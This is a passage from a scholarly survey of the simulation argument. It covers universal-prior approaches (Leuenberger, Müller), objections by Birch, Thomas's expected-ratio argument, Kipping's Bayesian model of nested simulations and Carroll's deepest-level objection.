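Leuenberger looks instead for the shortest program that generates the philosopher's conscious experience, which he assumes has some mathematical description. He divides it into four parts:

1. Compute the entire history of the universe.
2. Find the philosopher's mind in it.
3. Work out, from the physical events there, what computations the mind performs.
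4. Derive the experience from those computations.

The first and last parts are the same for the original and the copy, and the second differs little. But he argues that the third is much longer for the copy. In a brain, the movements of electric charge are close to the activity that matters. In the supercomputer, the program has to interpret the movements of charge as binary numbers, then as the coordinates and voltages of virtual cells, through several layers of software.

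If this makes the copy's program δ bits longer, the odds of being the original are 2ᵟ to 1. A difference of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one, and he expects the real difference to be much larger. The philosopher should therefore take the red door. He makes an exception for hardware built to work like neurons, which might need little interpretation. He also treats the odds as a measure of how much consciousness each substrate produces, and concludes that realistic brain simulations on ordinary computers would be far less conscious than brains.

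Both versions of the philosopher follow the same reasoning, so the copy walks through the red door too. With a thousand copies, 1,000 of the 1,001 versions would choose wrongly. Leuenberger can answer that the copies' experiences count for very little, but someone who doesn't already accept the universal prior has no reason to believe this.

The claim about the third part is also doubtful. The universe's history already contains the simulation software, including the part that turns the copy's state into speech for the video call. A program could point to that software and use it, which might take fewer bits than writing a new decoder. Reading a mind from the particles in a brain might also need a long decoder.

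Leuenberger's argument and the nested-world argument can lead to opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. Leuenberger compares two minds in the same universe, so specifying the laws adds the same program length for both. In the nested-world argument, the nested route has an advantage only because the outer world has simpler laws than ours.

### Probabilities for observer states

Unlike Leuenberger, Müller does not assume in *Law without law* (2018) that the philosopher is either the original or the copy. He starts from observer states, which are strings of bits that each describe everything an observer experiences and remembers at one moment. He then assigns a probability to each possible next state, given the earlier ones, without assuming that a world exists in which these states occur.

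The probabilities come from a version of the universal prior. If x is the string so far and b is the next bit, the probability of b is P(xb)/P(x), after an adjustment for programs that stop producing output. After a long run of 1s, for example, another 1 is very probable, because a short program also produces the longer run. In general, a possible next state is more probable when it takes less information to describe, given the earlier states.

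Müller proves that the experiences of an observer who follows these probabilities will probably come to fit a simple, computable world with probabilistic laws. If a K-bit program can compute the probabilities that a given world implies for the observer, there is at least a 2⁻ᴷ chance that the observer's experiences will come to match them. Müller derives the world from the probabilities for observer states, whereas Hutter starts with a world and then locates the observer in it.

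Müller describes a dying woman whose son promises to emulate her brain in a simulated paradise. Müller asks how probable it is that her next state is waking in paradise, rather than whether the emulation would really be her. He finds that the probability depends on whether anyone intervenes in the simulation from outside.

In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), Müller defends this theory, now called Algorithmic Idealism, against McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external world. Their main test case is the Boltzmann brain, a brain with false memories that forms by chance from randomly moving matter. In some cosmological models, such brains vastly outnumber ordinary ones, so the indifference principle implies that you are probably one of them.

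Müller answers that you are a state that both kinds of brain represent, not one of the brains themselves, and that the only meaningful question is what you will experience next. An ordinary future is far more probable than sudden disintegration, however many Boltzmann brains there are, because it continues the regularities in your memories. If he is right, Bostrom's share f does not settle what we should expect, since it also comes from counting brains.

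McQueen's first objection is that the theory does not explain what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self is something that jumps from state to state, then surgery that divides one person's brain between two bodies would leave one of them without a self, and nobody could tell which. If a self is only a bundle of connected states, something has to connect them. The usual account relies on continuity in space and time, which the theory has given up. Müller replies that the theory needs only states, all of which are equally real, and that physicists use quantum probabilities without agreeing on what those probabilities mean. He concedes that the comparison is limited, because physicists can check quantum probabilities by repeating experiments, whereas outsiders often cannot check what happens next from someone else's point of view.

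The second objection is that a state may contain information the observer is unaware of. In Müller's own example, an insect near the edge of a table may carry such information about the edge in its nervous system. Similarly, a Boltzmann brain might carry information about its chaotic surroundings, which would make its disintegration predictable. Müller replies that nearly all such brains would be statistically unrelated to their surroundings, because they form by chance.

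Each particular chaotic future is improbable, but there are enormously many of them, so their total probability matters too. That total stays small because a program for an orderly past followed by chaos has to specify when the order ends. Specifying one moment out of a million billion typically takes about 50 bits, which lowers the probability by a factor of about 2⁵⁰.

The reply works less well for simulated people. Simulators build a mind by an orderly process, so its state, including parts the person is unaware of, may well contain information about the computer that runs it. McQueen and Müller accept that such deceptive states are possible, and that the theory still has to explain how people should predict their future when they know only part of their own state.

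### Objections to the universal prior

No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly. A short program that has run for a million years without printing anything might still print our history tomorrow, and Alan Turing proved that no general method exists for determining which programs will eventually stop. Finding a program that produces a world puts an upper limit on the length of its shortest program, but in general we cannot prove that no shorter one exists. The 450 and 500 in the nested example could therefore only be upper limits.

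Defenders reply that the prior is an ideal to approximate, and Hutter quotes Solomonoff's description of it as a "gold standard". A speed prior can remove the problem in principle. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Leike and Hutter, 2016) proposes a version that a computer can calculate, but the time required grows doubly exponentially. If the calculation took 2 to the power of 2ⁿ steps for n bits, 10 bits would require 2¹⁰²⁴ steps.

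Another objection is that the prior leaves out worlds that no program can compute. Schmidhuber answers that there is no physical evidence that ours is one of them, because a short program might generate what looks like quantum randomness. If the randomness is real, no program can compute the outcomes, but the prior can still be useful. Solomonoff showed that predictions based on it approach the correct probabilities as data accumulate, provided that a program can compute those probabilities. This does not help with worlds whose probabilities are themselves uncomputable. Schmidhuber also considers more powerful machines that can revise what they have already printed. These allow more worlds, but it can be impossible to establish whether a given output will ever stop changing. A more modest response is to use the prior only for the share of one's credence given to computable worlds.

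The assumption that each extra bit halves the probability is also open to question. Some preference for short programs is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many programs and at most a thousand of them can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. Probabilities must therefore eventually become very small as programs get longer, but they could fall much more slowly than by half per bit, or even rise for a while first. The odds of 2⁵⁰ in the nested example depend on the exact rate at which they fall.

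Probabilities based on program length also depend on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The standard reply is the compiler theorem, which says that any universal machine can imitate any other if its program starts with a suitable compiler, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to the length of any shortest program. This difference usually matters less for predictions as data accumulate. McQueen and Müller therefore count a result as a prediction of Algorithmic Idealism only if it holds for every universal machine.

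That reply fails for the choice between the direct and the nested route. Both produce the same observations, so no amount of data can distinguish them, and the effect of the choice of machine never fades. If two machines need 200-bit compilers to imitate each other, each route could be up to 200 bits longer or shorter on the second machine. The nested route's 50-bit advantage on the first machine could become an advantage of up to 450 bits or a disadvantage of up to 350.

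Leuenberger requires the machine to be as simple as possible. This is circular if we measure simplicity by program length, because we then need another machine to measure it on. We could instead rely on an intuitive sense of simplicity and accept only machines that can imitate one another with very short compilers. With 20-bit compilers, the difference between the routes could change by at most 40 bits, so the 50-bit advantage would survive, but each compiler would have to be shorter than three characters of ordinary text.

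## What simulated people can infer about their simulators by argument alone

All the estimates of what simulators could compute come from studying the world around us. If that world is simulated, its physics may be nothing like the physics of the simulators' world, and the estimates may have no bearing on what simulators can do. The simulation argument then seems to undermine itself, because the stronger its case that we are simulated, the less reason we have to trust the evidence it starts from.

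### Two conditional claims

Bostrom replies with two conditional claims that he thinks we can know without knowing whether we are simulated:

- If we are simulated, the simulators' world permits simulations and contains at least one, and the third of his propositions is true.
- If we are not simulated, our evidence about computing is sound and the original reasoning applies, so at least one of the three propositions is probably true.

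One of the conditions must hold, so he concludes that the disjunction survives.

Whether the first claim is true depends on the wording of the third proposition. In the FAQ where he gives this reply, Bostrom words it as the claim that we almost certainly live in a simulation, which adds little to the assumption that we do. In his 2003 paper, he words it as the claim that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated, which does not follow from that assumption. The simulators' computers might be too weak to run any simulation but ours, while billions of unsimulated people have similar experiences.

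The second claim assumes that we are unsimulated, so the credence we give to that case can't also count toward our being simulated. The reply therefore defends the disjunction but doesn't establish how likely we are to be simulated.

### Birch's charge of selective scepticism

Birch (2012), in *On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism*, argued that Bostrom needs us to trust science about computers while doubting that we have physical hands. He set out three claims that cannot all be true:

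1. We have good evidence about the physical limits of computation.
2. We have no good evidence for anything that would show whether we are simulated, such as having two physical hands.
3. We know at least as much about our own bodies as about the limits of computation.

Bostrom needs the first claim to show that a mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of simulations. He also needs the second, because if it were false, we would have direct evidence that we are unsimulated and should use that evidence instead of the indifference principle. He therefore has to reject the third, and Birch sees no good reason to do so.

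Birch also considers the reply from the two conditionals, which he thinks shows at most that if we are unsimulated, a share x of people like us are simulated. He changes Bostrom's DNA example to argue that this does not commit us to a credence of x in being simulated. In his version, you hear that 60 per cent of people carry a certain stretch of DNA, but only non-carriers reliably hear the true figure. Birch doubts that your credence in being a carrier must then be at least 60 per cent.

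Whether he is right depends on how likely carriers are to hear "60". If you knew only that either you are a carrier or the true share is 60 per cent, your credence that you are a carrier should be at least 60 per cent. It should be 60 per cent if the share is 60 per cent, and if the share is anything else, you must be a carrier. But you also know that you heard "60", which is more specific. Suppose every whole-number share from 1 to 100 per cent was equally likely beforehand. If carriers hear a random number from that range, your credence should be about 56 per cent. If only one carrier in a thousand hears "60", it should be about 11 per cent.

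In the simulation argument, the corresponding question is how often simulated people find evidence that computers could run huge numbers of simulations. If simulators usually create worlds in which computing looks difficult, finding such evidence counts against being simulated. We can't estimate how often simulators create such worlds without assuming something about the simulators themselves.

Simulated people cannot infer a minimum for their simulators' computing power from the computers that seem possible in their own world. A simulated computer cannot do more computing than the machine that runs it, but nobody here has built a planet-sized computer. As Birch points out, simulators only have to make such a computer appear possible, which they could do by giving one observer the right experiences. For all that observer knows, the simulators need a computer the size of a galaxy to simulate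 a single person.

Birch allows one exception, based on work by the philosopher Adam Elga. If you had reason to think that your exact experiences occurred twice, once in a brain and once in a computer, you could trust your science and still be unsure which of the two you were. Birch then loosens this condition, so that simulated and unsimulated people need only have equally reliable evidence about the limits of computation. They would if most simulated people lived in accurate replays of the simulators' past, as in Bostrom's ancestor simulations. But Birch argues that we have no reason to assume simulators would be so truthful.

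Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, rejects the indifference principle instead. He assigns a very low prior probability to any hypothesis on which our ordinary methods of learning about the world fail, and admits that this begs the question against someone who believes we are simulated. He also describes a case in which the simulation argument would not undermine itself. David Chalmers holds that a simulated tree can be a real tree, made of computation. If so, simulated people can be right about what their world contains and wrong only when they conclude that nothing lies beyond it. But this does not show that the simulators' computers resemble ours.

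### Comparing whole worlds

Bostrom's principle divides your credence about who you are among the people in one world. But you can usually work out which person you are from a detailed enough description of that world. If you expect your descendants to run nine simulations of this century, none of which will include the chipped blue mug on your desk, you can conclude that you are the unsimulated person who has the mug.

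This is a poor reason to feel confident, because simulated people can reason in the same way about their own mugs. Another form of the argument shows why by comparing whole worlds. Imagine ten possible worlds, each with one unsimulated Earth and nine simulated ones. Someone with exactly your experiences lives on the unsimulated Earth in the first world, and on a different simulated Earth in each of the others. If nothing about your experiences makes them more likely to occur on an unsimulated Earth, the ten worlds should have equal prior probabilities. They all predict what you see, so your evidence does not favour any of them. If you give the first world a credence of 5 per cent, you must give the other nine a total of 45 per cent.

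This form of the argument avoids Birch's charge because each possible world has its own physics and bodies, so you don't have to trust your physics while doubting that you have hands. But the argument only constrains the ratio of probabilities between worlds of the same structure. You can satisfy it by giving the first world 0.1 per cent and the other nine 0.9 per cent in total, leaving 99 per cent that could go to worlds without simulations or to worlds whose simulators have completely different physics.

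The priors need not be exactly equal. Even if you think your experiences are ten times as likely to occur on the unsimulated Earth as on any particular simulated one, a thousand simulated Earths still give odds of 100 to 1 in favour of being simulated. If we extended this reasoning to worlds with different numbers of people, it would favour those with more observers, as SIA does, almost regardless of our evidence about computing.

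We also need a way to decide which worlds have the same structure, because two worlds may count as alike under one description and quite different under another. The difficulty resembles a familiar puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than half a metre, but if all volumes are equally likely, only an eighth do.

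### Thomas's argument from the expected ratio

Thomas argues for a stronger conclusion, that we are much more likely to be simulated than unsimulated. He does not assume that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. He asks what ratio we should expect if we are unsimulated, since in that case our evidence about computing describes the base world. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a reference class. Thomas provisionally uses people who live on minor variants of twenty-first-century Earth.
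2. Estimate the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people in that class, on condition that you are unsimulated. He thinks Bostrom's figures for computing power make this ratio high.
3. Apply the indifference principle. If all you know is that you belong to the class and that the ratio is r, the odds that you are simulated are r to 1.
4. Assume that the rest of your evidence makes little difference, either to those odds or to the expected ratio.

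The expected ratio can be high even if there are probably no simulations. In Thomas's example, if you are unsimulated, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody in the class is simulated and a 10 per cent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. The possibilities then have these relative weights.

| Possibility | Relative weight |
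|---|---|
| There are no simulated people, and you are unsimulated | 9 |
| There are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and you are unsimulated | 1 |
| There are 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, and you are simulated | 100 |

The weights of 9 and 1 come from the 90 and 10 per cent, and the 100 comes from the indifference principle. The odds that you are simulated are 100 to 10, or 10 to 1, which equals the expected ratio.

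The general proof works in the same way. For every possible ratio r,

P(simulated and ratio r) = r × P(unsimulated and ratio r).

Adding this up over all values of r and dividing by the probability of being unsimulated gives

P(simulated) / P(unsimulated) ≥ expected ratio, given that you are unsimulated.

The odds can exceed the expected ratio because there may also be worlds in which everyone in the class is simulated, perhaps by beings who never had a twenty-first century.

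This avoids the self-undermining objection because Thomas relies on our evidence about computing only for the case where we are not simulated. If we are simulated, he doesn't need to assume anything about the simulators' physics.

A starting credence of 10 per cent gives Thomas's odds of 10 to 1 in favour of being simulated under SIA, but not under SSA. Suppose you start with a credence of 10 per cent that there are 100 simulated people and one unsimulated person, and 90 per cent that there is just one person, who is unsimulated. Under SIA, your credence in the first possibility, given that you are unsimulated, is still 10 per cent, because both possibilities contain the same number of unsimulated people. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is then 10, which gives Thomas's odds. Under SSA, being unsimulated is strong evidence against the first possibility, in which only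 one person in 101 is unsimulated. Your credence in it, given that you are unsimulated, is about 0.11 per cent, so the expected ratio is 0.11 and the odds are about 9 to 1 against being simulated.

Thomas can reply that ordinary forecasts support the higher figure. People who predict future technology do not cut their estimate by a factor of 90 on the grounds that, if there were going to be many simulations, they would probably be living in one. Doing so would be a form of the doomsday argument. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects that argument, but it has a drawback. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion simulated people for each unsimulated one, the expected ratio is 1,000, so even overwhelming evidence that our descendants will never run simulations would leave us almost certain that we are simulated.

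### What counts as evidence

Weatherson worried that unsimulated people might have evidence that simulated people lack. On one view, your evidence is everything you know. An unsimulated person knows that they have eyeballs, while a simulated person may only seem to have them. Chalmers would answer that the simulated person has eyeballs too, in the sense the word has in their world.

Thomas therefore uses a harder example. We would ordinarily say we know that the universe is more than 10 billion years old and was mostly lifeless for much of that time. To save computation, simulators may make most of the universe only appear to exist. If the reference class contains only people whose worlds really are vast and mostly lifeless, the expected ratio falls. For example, if one simulated person in a million lives in such a world, a ratio of a million falls to 1. But if the class is wider, our knowledge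 of the universe is further evidence that we are unsimulated, and step 4 fails.

Thomas suggests three ways out. One is to treat evidence as how things appear, so that simulated and unsimulated people can have the same evidence. Another is to argue that we do not know the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. On this view, the appearances alone make it likely that we are simulated, and this could prevent us from knowing that they are accurate, even if they are. Thomas thinks this position is defensible but admits he has no compelling argument for it.

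The third is to accept that an unsimulated person's evidence shows they are unsimulated, but argue that a reasonable person might still doubt it. This gives up part of his conclusion, which was about what our evidence supports. His argument is therefore strongest for people who already think evidence consists of appearances.

### What we would know about the simulators

If we are simulated, the world that runs our simulation contains at least one computation that produces experiences like ours. Birch says a simulated observer could confidently infer only that at least one advanced civilisation could run at least one ancestor simulation. Even this assumes too much, because the simulation might not replay anybody's past. Schwarz adds that random movements of matter might have formed the computer, in which case there might be no civilisation either.

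Most of what people say about simulators needs further premises.

| Claim | Extra premise needed |
|---|---|
| Somebody built the computer | Such computers rarely form by chance |
| The simulators have similar physics | Most simulated people like us live in worlds that copy the simulators' laws |
| The simulators descend from humans | Most simulated people like us live in replays of the simulators' own past |
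| The simulators are curious about history | They run these replays to learn about the past, and not for entertainment or some other reason |
| The simulators run many worlds | They have enough computing power and a reason to repeat the exercise |

These premises are about where most simulated people live, so evidence that simulators sometimes copy their own world is not enough to establish them. Suppose simulators run 1,000 worlds with the same laws as their own world and 999,000 with invented laws, and each world has the same number of people like us. If we cannot tell which kind of world we are in, the indifference principle gives only a 0.1 per cent chance that our laws match the simulators' laws.

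Bostrom accepts that simulators might create people very unlike their own ancestors. He does not see how to estimate the probability that they resemble us, except perhaps by speculating about their motives. He focuses on ancestor simulations because the reasoning about them is more secure, but this does not make them more common.

Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why anyone would run such simulations in large numbers and why, if the purpose is research, they would simulate a whole world instead of a small region for a short time. One answer is that we don't know, but that some chance of people running them in large numbers is enough to raise the argument. But not knowing the simulators' motives gives us no reason to attribute a particular purpose to them.

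### Living at an unusual moment

An online essay, *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI*, argues that an interest in AI is evidence of being simulated. It assumes that people will create a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans, which will colonise the universe. You might be one of the first thousand people trying to influence this event, out of at least 100 billion who have ever lived. If you are unsimulated, your chance of being in that group is about one in 100 million.

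A superintelligence might want to know what other superintelligences it could meet, as enemies or as trading partners. It could simulate many histories and run the thoughts of the most influential people most often. Simulated people would then often be thinking about AI. If half of them belonged to the group of early thinkers about AI, being in that group would give a likelihood ratio of 50 million in favour of being simulated.

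The figure of one half is invented, however, and the ratio depends almost entirely on it. If only one simulated person in a million lives in a simulation containing only members of the group, and the rest live in replays of all human history, the ratio is about 100. If all simulated people live in full replays, the ratio is 1, because the group makes up the same share of simulated and unsimulated people. The essay acknowledges that its account of why a superintelligence would run these simulations is shaky.

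Living at this moment is much weaker evidence. About 8 billion of the 100 billion people born so far, or 8 per cent, are alive today. Even if every simulated person lived today, the likelihood ratio would be only about 12. Comparing ourselves with a vast future population would raise the ratio, but that relies on the same kind of reasoning as the doomsday argument. A comment on the essay suggests another explanation, that most civilisations end at about our stage, in which case living shortly before the end would not be unusual.

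The feature was also chosen after the fact. Another comment compares this to asking how probable it is that your name is Alex, given that your name is Alex. Nearly everyone has some rare property, and people who read arguments about AI and simulations are likely to be interested in AI whether or not they are simulated. Suppose someone might find any of a million features equally remarkable, and an unsimulated person has a one-in-100-million chance of having each. About one unsimulated person in a hundred then has at least one, so the likelihood ratio from finding one is at most about 100.

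The essay's defenders can answer that influence over the most important event in history is less arbitrary than a name. This is true if the event will be the most important and simulators would care about it. But other people have also believed they were about to change history, and the people who chose this event already expected AI to matter most.

Bostrom similarly suggests that extremely famous or influential people have an extra reason to think they are simulated if simulators run many partial simulations centred on such people, though he calls the reasoning murky. The same reasoning implies that ordinary people have some evidence against being simulated. If half of simulated people are famous but only one unsimulated person in a million is, being ordinary halves the odds of being simulated. Thomas responds to the general worry about uninteresting lives by suggesting that an ordinary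 person may be part of a whole-world simulation run for the sake of somebody else.

### A sample of possible rivals

The essay *Our Reality* develops the idea that a superintelligence is using simulations to study possible rivals. The simulator is a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that gathers resources for some arbitrary goal and is indifferent to human welfare. As it expands through space, it wants to know what other superintelligences it may meet, so it simulates many biological civilisations until they create a superintelligence, and samples the results. To save computation, it fakes most of the cosmos and of human history, and perhaps many of the people.

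The essay lists many features of our world that this would explain. We live shortly before the expected arrival of superintelligence, see no aliens, live early in the universe's history, suffer, and seem to be rushing towards dangerous AI. Several of these do little to distinguish the hypothesis from the view that we are unsimulated. For example, if evolved creatures almost always suffer in unsimulated worlds, and kind simulators would allow suffering in only one world in ten, our suffering favours an indifferent simulator over a kind one by about 10 to 1, but does not favour an indifferent simulator over no simulator.

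The list could also fit many different lives, because it includes opposing features. The essay counts the complexity of our world as evidence, because an accurate sample would need it, and also the simplicity of physical laws, because simple laws save computation. It concedes that the second point weakens the first. We would expect a complex world with simple laws under many hypotheses, including that nobody simulates us. The essay also takes our unusual interest in superintelligence as evidence for its view and our lack of exciting roles as evidence against simulations run for entertainment.

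We also can't multiply the likelihood ratios of these features as if they were independent, because several follow from living just before people create a superintelligence, and whoever compiled the list already knew what our world was like.

The essay also predicts that the simulation will end or reset after humans either lose control to a superintelligence or make sure that they never create one. If we were still here long afterwards, that would count against the hypothesis, but if the prediction were correct, there might be nobody left inside the simulation to confirm it.

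Even if an expanding AI wants this information, it may not need to simulate people like us. A comment points out that a much cruder model of human society, possibly with no conscious people, might predict which AI we would build. The essay accepts that efficient simulations might contain no observers, and that superintelligences might predict one another without simulations. According to another comment, a superintelligence that shared its creators' values would also want to know about rivals, so wanting this information does not show that our simulator is indifferent to us.

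The self-undermining objection applies here too. The essay treats most of the cosmos as probably fake, but it relies on facts about the cosmos to explain why the simulator expects rivals and why civilisations that arise early matter most. One possible reply is that a useful sample must reproduce the conditions outside the simulation. But then we must assume that the simulator wants an accurate sample before we can use our cosmology as evidence of what it wants.

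### Minds as by-products

Simulators might also be unaware that we exist. *Life In A Simulation*, a blog essay, imagines an alien programmer whose computer is powerful enough to use our universe as a random number generator. The program starts with the Big Bang, runs for a hundred billion years, then counts the electrons and outputs 1 if the number is odd and 0 if it is even.

According to the essay, this is more likely than a simulation whose creators care about us, because many programs need random numbers and few are written to study the behaviour of simulated beings. But we should compare the number of people in each kind of simulation, not the number of programs. On Earth, a random number generator can work with a few thousand bytes of memory, so programmers rarely have a reason to use one as large as a universe.

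Suppose aliens run 10²⁰ generators. If one in 10³⁰ happens to contain people like us, the expected number of inhabited generators is 10⁻¹⁰, and even a single deliberate simulation would far outnumber them. If one in 10¹⁰ does, the expected number is ten billion, which would outnumber a million deliberate simulations of the same size by 10,000 to 1. We have no data on which fraction is closer to the truth.

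Nothing we observe could help us choose between this hypothesis and the view that we are unsimulated. As the essay describes it, the simulators never intervene, and a universe with the same laws would look the same without them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every observation. The absence of messages somewhat favors this hypothesis over one in which the simulators like to contact their creations. But simulators who study us secretly would also send no messages, so we cannot tell from the absence of messages whether anyone is watching.

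## What running simulations tells us about our own place

As far as we know, nobody has yet run a simulation with conscious people in it. If our descendants do, they will have evidence that we lack, and Bostrom and Preston Greene both think it should make them confident that they are simulated themselves. By running ancestor simulations, they would show that a civilisation can survive to maturity and still want to run them, and it would be odd if almost no others did the same. Bostrom's first two propositions would then look false, which leaves the third, that almost all people like us are simulated.

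### Kipping's model

Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, turns this reasoning into a calculation. Kipping merges Bostrom's first two propositions into one "physical hypothesis" that nobody ever runs simulations with conscious inhabitants, whether because they can't or because they don't want to. The rival hypothesis is that the civilisation in the base world does run them. Kipping assigns each hypothesis a prior of 1/2.

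Under the simulation hypothesis, the base civilisation runs λ worlds. Each of these has a chance p of running λ worlds of its own, and so on, until the computing power that reaches a world is too small to simulate anyone. If we count the base world as generation 1, generation g contains pᵍ⁻²λᵍ⁻¹ worlds.

Thomas gives an example with convenient numbers. The base civilisation runs 100 worlds, each of those runs 100 more, and the process stops there. That makes 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 worlds, of which 101 contain simulations.

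Before anyone here runs a simulation, Kipping takes our evidence to be only that we exist in some kind of world. Both hypotheses predict this with certainty, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. We are in the base world if the physical hypothesis is true, or if the simulation hypothesis is true and we happen to be in the one base world out of 10,101:

P(base) = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10,101 ≈ 0.50005.

We are therefore very slightly more likely to be unsimulated than simulated, however many simulations there are. (A passage in the paper's discussion reverses the two, but its abstract and equations agree on this.)

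Once we run simulations, we know the physical hypothesis is false. Only one of the 101 worlds that contain simulations is the base world, so the probability that we are in it falls to 1/101, and the probability that we are simulated rises from just under 50 per cent to 99 per cent.

The prior affects only the starting figure. Kipping concedes that a prior of 1/2 may be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, which is much more complex than the alternative. With a prior of 1/3, the chance that we are simulated starts at 33 per cent but still ends at 99 per cent.

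The final figure depends on how many simulated worlds run simulations themselves. Kipping's general formula for P(base) after success is λ/N, where N is the total number of simulated worlds, and this approaches zero when there are many generations. But if computing power runs out after one generation of simulations, N equals λ and the formula gives 1, so a civilisation that ran simulations would know that it was in the base world.

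With two generations of simulations, as in Thomas's example, a civilisation that succeeds in running simulations has odds of pλ to 1 of being simulated itself, where pλ is the average number of the base civilisation's simulated worlds that go on to run simulations. If λ is 100 but only one simulated world in a thousand runs simulations, the odds are 0.1 to 1, or about a 9 per cent chance.

### Why success need not raise the odds

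Thomas disputes the common view that finding simulations in our world raises the odds that we are simulated. The discovery raises those odds only if simulated people are more likely than unsimulated people to make it. Thomas credits Lewis with observing that the opposite may well be true, because most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations. In the example with 10,101 worlds, the base world contains simulations, but only 100 of the 10,100 simulated worlds do.

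The table compares this example with two other sets of worlds. Suppose every world contains the same number of people with our present evidence, and they know how many worlds of each kind there are but not which one they live in. They then learn that their own world contains simulations.

| Set of worlds | Base worlds with / without simulations | Simulated worlds with / without simulations | P(simulated) before | P(simulated) after |
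|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's example | 1 / 0 | 100 / 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% |
| Few base worlds run simulations | 10 / 990 | 100 / 1,000 | 52.4% | 90.9% |
| Simulated worlds cannot run simulations | 10 / 990 | 0 / 1,000 | 50% | 0% |

Finding that our world runs simulations raises the probability that we are simulated when few base worlds run them, because about one simulated world in 11 contains simulations but only one base world in 100 does. In Thomas's example, the probability falls. The change looks small as a percentage, but the odds of being simulated drop from 10,100:1 to 100:1. If simulated worlds cannot run simulations at all, finding simulations in our world proves that we are not simulated.

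Kipping's calculation uses the same 10,101 worlds as Thomas's example, but in it finding simulations raises the odds of being simulated, because it also includes the physical hypothesis, under which an unsimulated person never finds simulations. An unsimulated person's chance of finding simulations, averaged over both hypotheses, is about one in 10,000, compared with one in 101 for a simulated person. Finding them therefore raises the odds of being simulated by a factor of about 100.

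That average depends on a counting rule. Kipping treats our existence as equally probable on both hypotheses, as SSA does. SIA gives 10,101 times as much weight to the simulation hypothesis, because it implies 10,101 times as many worlds like ours. The probability that we are simulated then starts at 99.98 per cent and falls to 99.0 per cent when we succeed in running simulations. Success is therefore evidence against being simulated under SIA, but evidence for it under SSA. The final figure is the same under both rules because success rules out the other hypothesis. Kipping argues that the results would hardly change if we counted people instead of worlds, provided that each world had about the same number. This is true under SSA but does not address SIA.

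Kipping also calculates the probability that we are simulated if our world contains no simulations. With λ = 100, it is 49.7 per cent, slightly lower than before. If success in running simulations would raise our credence that we are simulated, learning that we will never succeed must lower it, but only slightly here because success was already improbable. No consistent set of probabilities allows both outcomes to count in favour of the simulation hypothesis, though a reader of Carroll's blog joked that its believers win either way, taking success as a sign that we are simulated and failure as a sign that our simulation is too limited to run others.

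### What exactly one discovers

All these figures assume that people know their world contains conscious simulated people. Thomas imagines finding a secret laboratory that runs quadrillions of whole-world simulations. On some views of evidence, we learn only that there appear to be simulations, because we can hear the computers making the right noises but have no direct access to what happens inside them. Thomas sees no reason why simulated people should be much more likely than unsimulated people to have this experience, so the odds that we are simulated may barely change.

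The discovery also supports Thomas's own argument, which relies on the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, less than one might expect. Finding the laboratory could make that ratio enormous. But the argument also requires that the rest of our evidence makes little difference, and the laboratory is itself evidence about whether we are simulated. We could avoid this problem by comparing ourselves only with people who have found simulations in their own world, but then the ratio may be no higher than before. In the example with 10,101 worlds, there are 10,100 simulated worlds for each base world, but only 100 of them contain simulations.

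Finding a simulation also doesn't make it likely that we live in that particular one, because we can usually tell ourselves apart from the people inside it. We couldn't do so if the simulation contained someone with exactly our experiences, including that of finding the laboratory.

### The shortage of computing power at deeper levels

The physicist Sean Carroll (2016) argues in *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation* that nested simulations are a problem for the claim that we are probably simulated. He credits this argument to a young audience member at a conference. A simulated civilisation has less computing power than the civilisation that simulates it, so its own simulations must be coarser. However powerful the base civilisation is, there must be a deepest level where people cannot run realistic simulations.

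If each civilisation that can run simulations runs many, most people live at the deepest level, where no one can simulate a civilisation. In the example with 10,101 worlds, 10,000 are at that level. If we are typical, we are probably there too, and will never be able to simulate a civilisation ourselves. But the argument began with the premise that we can easily imagine doing so. Carroll concludes that one of the premises must be false.

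The two claims are logically compatible, since somebody else may be able to do what we cannot. The problem is that our evidence that simulations are feasible comes from how computers work here, and the conclusion suggests that computers here will never run one. Kipping replies that people at the deepest level could still run very detailed simulations that fall short of consciousness, and so could reasonably think that conscious ones were possible. This explains how they might accept the premise, but it does not give them good evidence for it. Thomas's argument handles the problem better, because it uses our evidence about computing only for the case where we are unsimulated.

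Carroll doubts that simulations are easy, and sees almost no justification for assuming that we are typical when observers differ greatly and we know something about our own situation. The indifference principle doesn't require that we are typical, but it does require that life at the deepest level looks like ours. If worlds at that level are so coarse that their inhabitants notice, then our not noticing any coarseness suggests that we live at another level.

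Several readers of Carroll's post suggested that deeper worlds could be slower instead of coarser. If a computer takes a year to simulate a month, the people inside notice nothing, because their thoughts slow down along with everything else. But the delays multiply, so with that ratio at every level, one year ten levels down takes 12¹⁰ years in the base world, or about 62 billion. Another reader pointed out that slowing down also does not save memory, because each computer must still store the whole state of the world it runs. A base civilisation could support any number of levels, but only if it had unlimited time and memory.

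In the blog essay *The View From Ground Level*, Scott Alexander asks what a world at the deepest level of simulation would be like, though he warns readers to treat his anthropic arguments as trolling. He thinks its laws would have to rule out Turing machines, because anyone with enough time and resources can expand a Turing machine until it runs a full simulation. Brains would then have to work by some other physics. The simulators might run them elsewhere and send in the results, and an anatomist who opened a skull might find a featureless crystal.

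Alternatively, the laws might allow computers but not conscious ones. Scientists there could explain everything except consciousness, so Alexander suggests that our difficulty in explaining it may be a sign that we are at the deepest level.

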